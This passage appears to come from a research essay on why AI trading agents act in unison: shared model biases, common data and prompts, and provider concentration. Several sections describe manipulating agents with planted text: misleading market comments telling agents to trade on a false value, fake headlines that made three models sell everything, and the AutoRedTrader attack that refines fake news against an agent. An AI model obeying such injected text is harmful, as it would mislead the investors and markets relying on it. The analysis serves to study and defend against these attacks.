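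That conclusion is too strong, because this way of measuring errors gives a high correlation even between forecasters who have nothing in common. Both errors contain the same outcome $o$. If two forecasters choose their probabilities $p$ at random, independently of each other and of the outcome, the correlation between their errors is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(o)}{\mathrm{Var}(o) + \mathrm{Var}(p)}$$

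When half the questions resolve Yes, $\mathrm{Var}(o)$ is 0.25. If two forecasters choose probabilities independently at random with a standard deviation of 0.2, $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ is 0.04 and their errors have a correlation of 0.86, which is higher than the correlation between the three models' errors. Correlating the errors separately for questions that resolved Yes and questions that resolved No would remove this effect. The average errors are better evidence of a shared bias, because all three models overestimated the chance of Yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points.

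In *AI and Financial Fragility*, McClellan (2025) had eight models from the United States, Canada, France and China predict the prices of nine companies' shares and two index funds, at horizons from a day to a year. On average, the predictions of every pair of models were positively correlated, even when the models came from different countries. The lowest mean correlation was 0.27, between Claude and Mistral. Predictions for the next day were the most alike. For predictions one month ahead, Claude's median correlation with each of the other models was below 0.1.

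These figures warrant caution. The correlation for one share at one horizon appears to rest on about five predictions from each model, and two unrelated series of five numbers correlate above 0.5 about 20% of the time. McClellan also defines covariance using returns but correlation using "values". If those values are prices, models would correlate almost perfectly just by staying close to the share's previous price, which the prompt gave them.

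All the dates lay in the past, too. Ren and colleagues describe research in which models recalled exact index levels and returns from before the end of their training data, and none from afterwards. Models that have memorised the same price will agree about it, but memory cannot make them agree about tomorrow's. Agreement in a backtest may therefore exaggerate agreement in live trading. (Memory does not explain Spiro's result, since the correlation was 0.78 after Spiro removed the questions whose answers the models had probably seen.)

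Live calls largely avoid the problem of memory. The three models in Zhang's record answered separately, without seeing one another's calls, and were still almost unanimous when all three made a call. Zhang explains how this could happen with a simple model of each call:

$$g_j = \mathrm{sign}(z + b + e_j)$$

Here $z$ is a signal that all the models receive, $b$ is their shared lean towards buying, and $e_j$ is noise specific to model $j$. A positive total gives a Buy. In the extreme case, there is no common signal and the noise is independent, with a standard deviation of 1. Without a lean, all three models buy one time in eight. With a lean of 2, each model buys 97.7% of the time and all three buy 93% of the time, even though they share only the lean.

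Zhang's models also differed more than the unanimous calls suggest. DeepSeek issued 205 Sells in 746 calls, while Claude issued 20 in 1,109. Most of DeepSeek's Sells are missing from the comparison because at least one other model made no call on the same share that day.

*Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) found the same lean in a much larger test. Models predicted gains in 69–76% of tasks about companies in the S&P 500 index, although prices rose in only 51%. Further training on forecasting reduced this optimism, so developers can correct it. A constant lean also does little to synchronise the timing of trades, because it produces steady buying, whereas a rush to sell requires models to change direction together.

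### Do more capable models agree more?

The panel experiment by Ross and colleagues is better suited to this question. The line they fitted to each model's trades includes a constant, which absorbs any steady tendency to buy. The models' residuals therefore correlate only if the models depart from their usual behaviour in the same scenarios.

For each of the 21 possible pairs of the seven models, the researchers calculated the correlation between the two models' residuals. They tested whether it depended on the models' average capability and on whether the same company had made both. They used two measures of capability that are unrelated to trading. One was MMLU-Pro, an exam in many academic subjects, and the other was Elo scores from a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

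Pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated residuals. The regression explained 47.5% of the variation between pairs when capability was measured by Elo score and 58% when it was measured by MMLU-Pro. Capability was statistically significant in both cases, but having the same provider was not ($p = 0.39$ and $p = 0.28$). A single model's residual had a variance of 0.021, and averaging any number of models could not reduce this below 0.010. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a mean correlation of about 0.48, so averaging an unlimited number of models like these would reduce the variance about as much as averaging two independent ones. Ross and colleagues conclude that using models from more providers does not address the main cause of the correlation.

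The statistical evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest. The researchers appear to treat the 21 pairs as independent observations, but each model belongs to six pairs, so one unusual model can move six observations. For example, suppose the weakest model, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, answers more or less at random, while the other six all correlate at exactly 0.6. The paper's text reports seven models but its appendix lists capability scores for eight, so this example assumes that GPT-5.4 nano was left out. Capability makes no difference among the six stronger models, yet a regression on the published MMLU-Pro scores would give an $R^2$ of 0.91, because the weak model lowers the correlation in every pair it belongs to. A fairer test would shuffle the capability scores among the seven models many times and count how often the shuffled scores fit as well as the real ones.

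The finding about providers is weaker still. The eight listed models come from four companies, two from each. Whichever model is left out, only three of the 21 pairs share a provider, far too few to establish that a common provider makes no difference. Most of the listed models are also small and cheap, and the companies have since released much stronger ones. The two measures of capability rank GPT-5.4 nano very differently, third of the eight on Elo and seventh on MMLU-Pro.

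Other evidence points the same way. In the eleven-agent game described earlier, only the agents built on frontier models had clearly correlated choices. Zhang cites research on more than three hundred models in which the larger and more accurate ones had the most correlated errors, even when their providers and architectures differed. It is therefore plausible that more capable models make more correlated choices, but seven models are too few to show how steep the trend is or whether it continues among today's best models.

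The floor is the correlation multiplied by the variance of the residuals, so more capable models need not raise it even if they correlate more. If the correlation doubles from 0.3 to 0.6 while the variance falls from 0.03 to 0.01, the floor drops from 0.009 to 0.006. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that capability can affect both quantities, but they report one floor for the whole panel, so their experiment does not show whether more capable models raise or lower it.

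### What mixing model families can remove

The split of residuals that Ross and colleagues propose shows how much a market could gain from using several model families. Call the variances of the family component, the component common to all agents and the individual noise $\sigma_a^2$, $\sigma_p^2$ and $\sigma_\xi^2$, with a sum of $\sigma_r^2$. The correlation between two agents is then

$$\rho_w = \frac{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_r^2} \ \text{ within a family}, \qquad \rho_c = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_r^2} \ \text{ across families}$$

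In a large population divided equally among $K$ families, two agents chosen at random belong to the same family with probability $1/K$, so the mean correlation is

$$r = \rho_c + \frac{\rho_w - \rho_c}{K}$$

Adding more families shrinks the second term but doesn't change $\rho_c$. The table compares two large populations in which agents of the same family have a correlation of 0.5. The populations differ only in how much of that correlation comes from the family component.

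| Number of families | Family 20%, population 30%: mean correlation | Effective agents | Family 40%, population 10%: mean correlation | Effective agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 2.5 | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 2.9 | 0.20 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 3.1 | 0.14 | 7.1 |
| Unlimited | 0.30 | 3.3 | 0.10 | 10.0 |

A regulator who could see only a market with one model family could not tell which of the two populations it was looking at, because both start with a correlation of 0.5. To learn whether diversification would help much, it would have to compare agents across families. Begin and colleagues measured correlations of 0.68 within a model and 0.40 between models, which offer a rough guide. With those values, a large population would be equivalent to 1.5 independent agents with one family, 1.9 with two and at most 2.5 with any number. The measured correlations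 come from small models answering quiz questions, so the figures for trading could be quite different.

The split assumes that the family components are independent of one another, so it cannot represent a tendency that strong models from rival companies share and weak models lack. This pattern appeared in the panel experiment. If it holds, swapping one company's best model for another's would reduce the correlation only slightly. Swapping it for a weaker model might reduce the correlation more, but few funds would do this because their analysis would get worse.

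### Similar representations and similar forecasts

Two agents can also give different forecasts while analysing the market in the same terms. Qiu and Han (2026), in *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets*, separate an agent's representation of the market from the forecast it derives. Their simplified agent converts the state of the market $S$, such as prices, volatility and order flow, into a list of features $h_i(S)$. It then multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

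$$f_i(S) = \theta_i^{\top} h_i(S)$$

Imagine two agents that both reduce the clothing retailer's situation to its recent price change and its profit surprise. If one agent puts most of its weight on the price and the other on the profit, their representations are identical and their forecasts differ. The difference between any two forecasts splits neatly into two parts:

$$f_i - f_j = (\theta_i-\theta_j)^{\top}h_i + \theta_j^{\top}(h_i-h_j)$$

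The first part comes from different weights and the second from different features. Averaging over market states gives Qiu and Han's bound:

$$d_{\text{forecast}}(i,j) \le C_1\lVert\theta_i-\theta_j\rVert + C_2\, d_{\text{repr}}(i,j)$$

Here $d_{\text{forecast}}$ is the typical distance between the agents' forecasts, $d_{\text{repr}}$ is the typical distance between their features, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants that depend on how large the weights and features can be. Agents with similar features and weights must make similar forecasts, but agents with very different features may still make the same forecast.

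Qiu and Han predict that similar representations are dangerous even when forecasts differ. They propose simulating two groups of agents to test this. Forecasts would be equally diverse on average in both groups, but representations would be similar in one and varied in the other. They expect the groups to behave alike in calm conditions. Under large shocks, the group with similar representations should trade more in unison and suffer more extreme losses. The paper reports no results from this test. Its policy section refers to a "finding" that markets become fragile before representations are identical, but this is also a hypothesis.

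The bound does not imply the prediction either, because agents that share a feature can disagree more in a crisis. Suppose two agents both watch the latest price change. One expects a further move half as large in the same direction, and the other expects half of the change to reverse. After a fall of 1% their forecasts are 1 percentage point apart, and after a fall of 10% they are 10 points apart. However, a common representation guarantees common blind spots. If the features take the same values on an ordinary day and on the day before a default, neither agent can tell the two days apart, whatever weights it uses.

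Measuring representations would be difficult in practice because a firm that rents a language model usually sees only its answers, not its internal features. Calculating the distance between two agents also means subtracting one list of features from the other, which requires lists of the same length, and rival language models often have lists of different lengths.

### Evidence that models differ

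Several experiments have found that models vary a good deal. Cheng, Hu and Li (2026), in *When Machines Disagree*, used six leading models to predict returns from news headlines and found substantial differences between providers. These differences came from systematic variation in causal reasoning rather than noise. Shares on which the models disagreed more earned lower returns afterwards.

Models whose choices are correlated can still trade against each other. In the panel experiment, the residuals had an average correlation of 0.48. If two models choose between buying and selling equal amounts, and their choices have that correlation, they take opposite sides about a quarter of the time.

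Models can also diverge when they interact over many rounds. *Machine Spirits* (2026) placed six agents in a laboratory market for fifty periods and found that behaviour varied widely between language models. In *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), language-model investors decided whether to withdraw their money from a mutual fund, and their differing beliefs weakened their coordination. In settings like these, a small difference in an early round can change the prices or choices that every agent faces later, so models that would answer a single question alike may still end up acting differently.

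### Ignoring the crowd and still agreeing

Hansen and Lee (2025), economists at the US Federal Reserve, found that language models copy other traders less than people do. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, they repeated an earlier experiment, replacing its 32 financial professionals with four language models. A share is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Each trader gets a private signal, white for 100 or blue for 0, which is right 70% of the time. The trader also sees the current price and the earlier trades, and says what it would do for each signal. A trader that would buy on either signal, after most others have bought, is herding.

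Across two versions of the experiment, the models followed their private signals in 61–97% of decisions, and the professionals did so in 46–51%. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2026) gives updated results for each model. In the first version, in which following the signal is always best, Llama 3 did so in 98% of decisions, Claude 3.7 in 71%, Nova Pro in 38% and Claude 3.5 in 37%. The last two often traded on one signal and did not trade on the other. None of the four models herded, and when one disregarded its signal, it traded against the crowd. The professionals herded in about 5% of decisions.

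In the second version there is only a 15% chance that the share's value has changed, and traders who receive signals know more about this than the dealer who sets the price. The price therefore reacts too little to earlier trades, so following them can be profitable. The models still did not follow them. In one round, four of the six earlier traders had bought and one had sold, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 reasoned that a white signal made the share worth 0.7 × 100 = 70, so it would buy, and that a blue signal made it worth 30, so it would sell. Taking the earlier trades into account would have given 96 with a white signal and 83 with a blue one. Both values are above the price, so buying was the better choice with either signal.

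The models avoided herding partly because they overlooked useful information, and better instructions can change that. When Hansen and Lee gave them guidance on maximising profit, the models herded in 47% of decisions and their average payoff in the second version rose from 3.8 to 15.0. A trading firm would have good reason to give its agents such guidance.

The models' independence also depends on how they respond to other people's opinions. In *Fin-Bias* (2026), models read company reports with and without analysts' ratings. When the reports included the ratings, many models had average scores above 90% for agreement with the analysts. Commercial models still scored from the mid-80s to the low 90s without the ratings, so copying cannot explain that agreement. The reports may have led models and analysts to the same view, or both may lean towards Buy.

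Another of Hansen and Lee's tests suggests that training text can give different models the same habits. When green was the good signal and red the bad one, the models followed their signals in 99% of decisions. When the researchers swapped the colours, the models did so in only 51%, and in a quarter of decisions they traded the wrong way on both signals. The instructions stated what each colour meant, so the most likely explanation is that the models had learned the usual associations of red and green from human writing.

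Hansen and Lee define herding narrowly, as disregarding private information to follow the market, and their study does not cover the risk of many firms using similar models. But the second version shows how agents can agree without imitation. Claude 3.7, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 always bought on white and sold on blue, so all three would have placed the same trade if given the same signal. They would have done so despite differences in their stated reasoning. Both Claude models calculated the share's value from the signal alone in 99% of their explanations, while Llama 3 did so in only 4%.

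In the experiment, the agents' trades differed because their signals differed. If each agent follows its own signal, two agents make the same trade 58% of the time, a correlation of 0.16, and about 700 out of 1,000 agents trade in the right direction. If all 1,000 follow the same signal, their trades have a correlation of 1, and all of them are wrong 30% of the time. This isn't herding by Hansen and Lee's definition, because no agent has copied another.

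## Shared data, news and prompts

Shared inputs can synchronise trades even if the agents' models have little in common. Trading firms buy much of their price data, company accounts and news from outside suppliers, and people who build agents copy instructions from published designs. If agents at two funds receive the same wrong figure, both can make the same mistake at the same moment.

### How one error reaches many agents

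Suppose the clothing retailer earned £80 million, a fifth less than analysts expected, and its shares have settled at £9. Ten funds' agents use different models, and their estimates of a share's value range from £8.50 to £9.50, so some buy and others sell. Now suppose their data supplier drops a digit and reports the profit as £8 million. The agents disagree more than before, with estimates from £3 to £5, but every estimate is now below £9, so all ten sell. They also sell at about the same time, because they received the figure together. Using different models keeps agents on both sides of the market only while the models' estimates differ by more than the data error shifts them.

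The form of the input affects whether an agent can detect an error. An agent that reads the whole company report may detect that a profit of £8 million does not fit the sales figures, but one that receives only a sentiment score (a single number for how good or bad the news is) has nothing to check it against. Many agents use retrieval, in which a system searches a collection of documents and adds the best matches to the prompt. If ten funds use the same search service, it may leave out the same footnote for all of them. A shared prompt can synchronise trades even when the data are correct. If a popular prompt template includes an instruction to sell after any profit shortfall above 15%, all the agents using it will sell on the retailer's report, including those that rate the shares as fairly priced.

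Agents usually share only some of their inputs. Suppose each agent averages $k$ documents whose errors are independent and have the same variance $s^2$, and a fraction $w$ of the documents is common to all agents. The correlation between two agents' errors is then

$$\mathrm{corr}(e_i, e_j) = \frac{w\,s^2/k}{s^2/k} = w$$

so agents that share half their documents have errors that correlate at 0.5.

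Song (2026), in *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets*, varied this fraction from none to all in backtests on minute-by-minute cryptocurrency prices. The agents saw identical market data, followed fixed risk controls and could not communicate. As the overlap increased, the mean correlation between their actions rose from 0.04 to 0.41. In a large population, this is equivalent to going from 25 independent agents to 2.4. The agents' average profits did not systematically improve.

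This is the most direct evidence that sharing information synchronises agents, because Song changed only the overlap. At zero overlap, identical price data alone produced almost no correlation. At full overlap, the correlation was far below the 1 that the simple formula predicts, and random variation in the models' answers may explain part of the difference. Trades in a backtest do not move prices, so Song's figures leave out any convergence from agents reacting to one another's trades. There is also some evidence from real investors. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, by Xiaoxue He, found that private investors' opinions of a share diverged more during ChatGPT outages.

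Other results are less clear. *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (2026) cites a stress test by Usman and Williamson in which a shared feed made agents' wording converge, but distributed sources had no reliable advantage when exposure was matched. This does not contradict Song, because similar wording does not necessarily lead to similar trades. The swarm study also shows how sharing can be hidden. Its trading managers came from four model families, but they all delegated research to sub-agents running on the same few models. GPT-5.5 alone accounted for about 60% of the sub-agents' recorded turns. A regulator who counted only the managers' model families would overestimate how independent their research was.

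### Forecasts from the same price history

Past prices are probably the input that trading agents share most often. In a study from September 2024, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o, now an old model, the last twelve weekly returns of ten unnamed shares and asked it to rank the shares by their likely return in the following week. They repeated this for 1,283 contests from a website where people had made the same forecasts. The most recent week's return affected GPT-4o's rankings more than ten times as much as the previous week's, compared with about three times for people. Agents that weight returns this way would all favour the same recent winners.

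Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the previous twelve monthly returns of the S&P 500 and asked whether the market would rise, fall or stay level over the next six months. The two models' sentiment had a correlation of 0.78, so together they were equivalent to about 1.1 independent forecasters. Chen and colleagues concluded that both models showed the same human behaviour.

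The correlation alone does not establish that. Both models received only the same twelve returns, so their answers would correlate if they responded to those returns in the same direction, whether from a human bias or sound reasoning. The similar weights both models put on past returns are better evidence of a common habit. Successive months also shared eleven of their twelve returns, so the test contains much less independent evidence than the number of months suggests.

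### A simulated market with accurate information

Ross and colleagues, whose panel experiment compared models' answers to separate scenarios, also ran two simulations in which agents traded repeatedly and moved the price. The market had one asset and lasted 100 rounds. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 in round 33 and fell to 90 in round 66. Language-model agents made up anything from none to all of the traders. The rest were noise traders, who buy and sell at random. Each agent saw the current and recent prices, its own cash and holdings, and an imprecise estimate of the true value. After each round the price changed according to

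$$P_t = P_{t-1} + \delta\,\frac{\text{net}_t}{N}$$

where $\text{net}_t$ is purchases minus sales, $N$ is the number of traders, and $\delta$ is large in a thin market, where modest orders move the price a long way.

Ross and colleagues tested three models, and with each one the average gap between the price and the true value fell steadily as the share of language-model agents rose. Agreement among agents therefore helped when their information was accurate.

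However, that result was close to guaranteed, because the noise traders ignored the asset's value while the agents had an estimate of it. A one-line program that bought below the estimate and sold above it would also have improved the price. Replacing noise traders with language models therefore shows that the models can use a good estimate, but not that they improve on the investors they might replace in a real market.

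The models differed in how much they traded for a given gap between value and price, a quantity that Ross and colleagues call $\lambda$. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite traded most aggressively, with $\lambda$ at about 1.51, and had the smallest remaining error when it made up the whole market (1.33). Claude Haiku 4.5 followed with 1.25 and an error of 1.69, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most cautious, with 1.15 and an error of 2.10. Three models are not many, but the price formula explains why the ranking could come out this way. If every agent trades $\lambda$ units for each unit of the gap $G$, the gap after one round is

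$$G_{t} = (1-\delta\lambda)\,G_{t-1}$$

With $\delta = 0.2$, Gemini's agents close 30% of the gap in a round and Sonnet's close 23%. But aggressive trading helps only in a market that can absorb it. With $\delta = 1.5$, Gemini's agents would overshoot the true value by so much that the error would grow every round, while Sonnet's would still eventually bring the price to the true value.

### The same market with misleading comments

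In the second simulation, Ross and colleagues added eight market comments to every agent's prompt in every round. The neutral version used general remarks that pointed in different directions. In the misleading version, every comment contained a claim that the value estimate was 25–30% too high and an instruction to trade on a lower figure.

With neutral comments, language-model agents still kept the price closer to the true value than noise traders did. The pricing error grew with the agents' share of the market when the comments were misleading, reaching five to seven times the error in a market of noise traders alone when the agents made up the whole market. The table shows how often the agents' orders pushed the price towards the true value.

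| Model | Correct direction, neutral comments | Correct direction, misleading comments |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 42% |

In round 33, for example, the true value jumped to 120, but an agent that believed the comments would have put it between 84 and 96, depending on how it did the sum. If the price was still near 100, the agent would have sold an asset it should have bought. Independent guesses could also produce an accuracy of around 50%, but they would mostly cancel out, as the noise traders' orders did. The much larger pricing error implies that the agents were wrong at the same time.

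It is less clear why they were wrong, because the comments told agents which value to use. The experiment therefore measures obedience to supplied text as well as shared reasoning. A model could reason well about the asset and still sell because its prompt told it to. Sonnet, the most capable of the three on general benchmarks, had the lowest accuracy, as one would expect if more capable models follow instructions more faithfully, but three models are too few to establish that. Ross and colleagues could have separated the two explanations by also testing the same false claim without telling agents what to do about it.

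The simulation does not isolate the effect of sharing either. Within each version, all agents received the same comments, and only the content of the comments differed between versions. A better comparison would give half the agents comments that the estimate was too high and the other half comments that it was too low. Each agent would receive as much false information as before, but the errors would largely offset. Song's backtests come closer to this design because they vary how much the agents share.

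Each market also contained only one model family. Ross and colleagues argue that shared comments would make errors fully correlated whatever the mix of models, but they did not run a mixed market. The accuracy figures suggest that errors would not be fully correlated, because if Gemini is right 68% of the time and Sonnet 42% in the same situations, they must take opposite sides in at least 26% of them. A mixed market might well have mispriced the asset too, but probably by less than a market of only Sonnet agents. The simulation also left out investors who knew the true value and ignored the comments. In a real market, such investors would have a strong incentive to buy, so the multiple of five to seven is not a forecast.

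### Fake headlines and copied opinions

Models from rival companies sometimes react to the same false story in the same way. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave a fake headline to GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and all three sold their whole position. They did so again after reading the fake press release that cost the American company Emulex $2.2 billion of its market value in 16 minutes in 2000. The hoaxer wrote that release to fool people, long before language models could trade, so the models are much less likely to have been obeying instructions here than in the simulation by Ross and colleagues.

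Wang and Saxena then simulated a market with 400 agents that made the same decisions as these models. One fake headline crashed the market in every run. The crashes depended on how the agents traded as well as on the headline, because each agent sold its whole position in a single order and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle.

One defence is to check a story with a second source before trading. None of the 15 academic agent designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed combined such a check with a record of where the information came from. The check helps only if the second source is independent. If two news sites reprint the same press release, an agent that consults both will just become more confident in any mistake in the release.

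Ren and colleagues describe an attack called AutoRedTrader, which generated fake financial news and refined it based on how the target agent reacted. About 69% of the fake items reached the agent's decision, but only 26.7% changed the trade. In another study they review, the agents' pricing shifted when a rival changed how market data were presented but none of the numbers. The layout of a popular data feed could therefore influence many agents even when every figure in it is correct.

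Agents can also pick up a common opinion from the documents they read. In one test, *Fin-Bias* replaced the analyst's rating in each company report with a randomly chosen false one and left the rest of the report unchanged. Models gave the false rating in 11% to 60% of cases, depending on the model, with GPT-5 at 34% and GPT-4 at 49%. The average in the paper's table is about 38%, although its text gives roughly 30%.

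Some of these matches could be coincidence, since a model may disagree with the real analyst even without seeing a false rating. When the report contained no rating, GPT-5 disagreed with the analyst about 13% of the time. A random false rating would match roughly half of those answers, or 6% of all cases, so most of the 34% must come from copying. The analysts' own ratings were also poor forecasts, matching the shares' later performance in 33% of cases, no better than picking one of the three ratings at random.

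Copying an opinion does not always make agents more alike. In *Fin-Bias*, when reports contained genuine ratings, GPT-5 and GPT-4 matched them about 95% and 96% of the time, so the two models must have agreed with each other in at least 90% of cases. If two models each independently followed a third of the false ratings and otherwise gave the analyst's real rating, they would agree in only five cases out of nine. False ratings that contradict the rest of a report could therefore make agents agree less often than genuine ratings would. But if both models followed the same false ratings, they would agree every time. *Fin-Bias* measures how often each model matches the rating, not how often the models match each other, so it does not show which of these happens.

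### Prompts that many agents share

Prompts strongly affect how agents trade. *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) simulates a stock market in which written instructions define each trader. For example, value investors are told to buy undervalued shares and sell overvalued ones, and trend followers are told to follow price trends. When Lopez-Lira varied the price from 0.1 to 3.5 times the share's fundamental value, value investors tended to buy below that value and sell above it. Trend followers responded less to the ratio of price to value and more to recent price movements. The agents kept to their instructions even when they lost money.

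Agents that share a model don't necessarily trade together. If a share falls to 10% below its fundamental value, an agent prompted to act as a value investor will tend to buy it, while a trend follower built on the same model will tend to sell. But because agents follow their prompts, giving a thousand of them the same prompt can synchronise their trades. Lopez-Lira warns that agents built on similar models might respond alike and amplify instability, and Ren and colleagues say the simulations showed that similar prompts produced correlated behaviour. Wang and Saxena cite a stress test by Apte in which shared prompts concentrated the actions of language-model traders in a simulation of how orders meet in a market.

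Instructions can have this effect without mentioning other traders. In Hansen and Lee's experiment, guidance on maximising profit was enough to make the agents herd. However, *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) reports that neither adding a strategic prompt nor allowing comments significantly changed AI traders' volume or profits. Their trades could still have become more or less alike, since neither measure shows which traders bought and which sold.

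Similar outcomes can mislead in the same way. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that language-model agents finished with more similar portfolio values than people did, and interpreted this as less variety in strategy. But prices in the agents' markets usually stayed close to fundamental value, and a trade at that price gives neither side a gain at the other's expense, so agents with opposite strategies would also have finished with similar portfolio values.

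The wording of a prompt can change an agent's trades. In *Shared Perception, Individual Decisions*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared prompts that described the same attitude to risk in different words. In 44% of the comparisons, the agents' actions differed by more than the threshold for ordinary variation between repeated runs. Two firms that want the same strategy may therefore trade somewhat differently if each writes its own prompt, but they would lose that variety if both copied the same template. Wang and Saxena report that builders copy a few published designs, the most popular of which has over 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. Stars measure interest rather than use, so the number of agents that trade with its prompts could be far smaller.

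Accidental variety is a poor safeguard because it comes from models reacting to differences that should not matter. Cao and colleagues also asked agents to be progressively more cautious, and in five of six tests the average order grew at least once as the prompts became more cautious. In one test it rose from 0.26% to 2.10% of the agent's wealth between the two most cautious prompts. Many firms adding the same warning to their prompts in a crisis could therefore not count on smaller orders. Rewording prompts also leaves some errors in place. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026), in *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, tested four models with three styles of prompt and found recurring faults in their recommendations, including financial misconceptions and reliance on outdated data.

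Cao and colleagues' solution is to separate reading the news from deciding what to trade. In their simulation of the Chinese stock market, a language model interprets public information once for each of three types of private investor: value, momentum and noise. All investors of one type receive the same scores, so a thousand agents need no more readings than fifty agents do. Each agent then adds a small random error to the scores and applies a mathematical rule that reflects its own holdings and attitude to risk.

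The design saves a great deal of computing, but it also gives every investor of one type nearly the same view. The standard deviation of an agent's own error is at most 0.03. If a shared score varied over time with a standard deviation of 0.1, the versions that two agents saw would have a correlation of at least

$$\frac{0.1^2}{0.1^2 + 0.03^2} \approx 0.92$$

Attitudes to risk mainly change how much each agent trades, so a misread announcement would tend to push all investors of one type in the same direction. Cao and colleagues built this common reading into the simulation as an assumption and did not test whether real investors share it. Their tests covered whether the simulation was realistic, controllable and cheap to run. A company that sells one sentiment score to many funds creates much the same arrangement in a real market, because the funds all depend on one reading of the news even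 if each applies its own trading rules.

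## Dependence on the same model, cloud and platform providers

A common provider can make agents act alike in two ways. Agents that use the same language model tend to form similar views while everything is working. Agents that depend on the same service stop, slow down or change their behaviour together when the service fails or its owner alters it. Either effect can occur without the other. If ten funds each run their own copy of Qwen, a Chinese model that anyone can download, they read the news in the same way, but no single fault will stop them all. Funds that run different models in one Amazon data centre may disagree about every share and still go offline together.

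### Millions of clients, two independent investors

The Herfindahl index (HHI) measures how concentrated a market is by adding up the squares of the providers' market shares:

$$\text{HHI} = \sum_m s_m^2$$

where $s_m$ is the share of provider $m$. A monopoly scores 1, and ten equal providers score 0.1. The index is also the probability that two customers picked at random use the same provider, which makes it useful for working out correlations. Kohli took consumer chatbots' shares in September 2026 as 80.5%, 10.9%, 5.9%, 1.8% and 1.0%. The largest share alone contributes 0.805² = 0.65, and the total is 0.66.

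Kohli's model divides the variation in agents' views into a personal part, which reflects each client's circumstances, and a part that comes from the language model. The personal part makes up a share $h = 0.4$ and is unrelated between clients. Within the model's part, a fraction $\rho_x = 0.48$ is common to every provider's models, and the rest is specific to one provider. Two agents have that last piece in common only if they use the same provider, so the mean correlation between their views is

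$$(1-h)\,[\rho_x + (1-\rho_x)\,\text{HHI}] = 0.6 \times [0.48 + 0.52 \times 0.66] \approx 0.49$$

In a large population, the effective number of independent investors is one divided by this figure, or about 2.0 even with millions of clients.

Kohli uses a concentration index of 0.28 for companies that buy direct access to models, which gives a value of 2.7. The value would be 3.5 with perfect diversity of providers (an index of zero) and 1.7 with a monopoly, so adding providers helps only a little.

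The personal share has a much larger effect. Kohli cites no measurement for the 0.4 and varies it from 0.2 to 0.9 elsewhere in the study. At consumer concentration, a share of 0.2 would give 1.5 effective investors and a share of 0.9 would give 12. The 0.48 comes from the panel of seven mostly small models described earlier. The formula also assumes that all clients of one provider get the same reading of the market, but randomness in models' answers would work like a larger personal share. "About two" is best read as an illustration of how few independent views there could be.

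### What the market shares count

The consumer market shares come from the web analytics company Statcounter. Statcounter's *ChatGPT falls to all-time low* (2026) explains that they count referrals, which are clicks from a chatbot's answer to another website, although Kohli describes them as usage. An investor who asks ChatGPT about a stock and then opens a broker's app is therefore not counted. A chatbot can also gain market share by showing more links, without gaining users. Grok is missing from the data because its referrals do not identify it as the source.

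Other measures show a less concentrated market. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) put ChatGPT's share of visits to the chatbots' own websites at around 53% in May 2026, down from 76% a year earlier. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), using Similarweb's October estimates for the seven largest chatbots, put ChatGPT at 56.6%, Gemini at 24.7% and Claude at 11.7%. For phone apps, Fortune (2026) reported shares of 45.3% for ChatGPT and 25.2% for Gemini.

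The business figures differ even on which company leads. In *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) used a survey of 495 decision-makers to estimate that Anthropic received 40% of American companies' spending on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. They work for Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic. The venture capital firm a16z, which has invested in OpenAI, put OpenAI's share at about 56%. The table applies Kohli's formula to each set of shares.

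| What the shares count | Largest share | HHI | Effective investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks from chatbots to websites, September 2026 (Kohli) | 80.5% | 0.66 | 2.0 |
| The same, April 2026 (Statcounter) | 76.9% | 0.61 | 2.1 |
| Visits to chatbot websites, October 2026 (Momentic) | 56.6% | 0.40 | 2.4 |
| Phone apps, early 2026 (Fortune) | 45.3% | about 0.3 | about 2.6 |
| Business spending (a16z) | about 56% | 0.31–0.51 | 2.2–2.6 |
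| Business spending, 2025 (Tully and colleagues) | 40% | 0.28 | 2.7 |

The effective number barely changes, so Kohli's conclusion holds despite the uncertainty about market shares. But none of these figures describes trading. Trading agents usually reach a model through a programming interface, which data on website visits and phone apps exclude. The business surveys include programming interface access but cover every industry, and Tully and colleagues attribute Anthropic's lead largely to software development. They also judged that only 16% of large companies' AI deployments were true agents. The right weights for order flow would be the amounts of money that each model's users trade, which nobody publishes.

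The formula also assigns each agent to one provider, but many firms use several. In a16z's survey, 78% of companies had OpenAI's models in production and 44% had Anthropic's, so at least 22% had both.

### Several brands on one model

Building a leading model is expensive, so most companies that sell AI products rent another company's model or adapt one that is free to download. Tully and colleagues found that companies bought 76% of their AI applications ready-made. They also report that the coding tool Cursor and the travel company Airbnb both rely on Qwen, though their customers would have little reason to suspect it. Investment apps can share a model in the same way.

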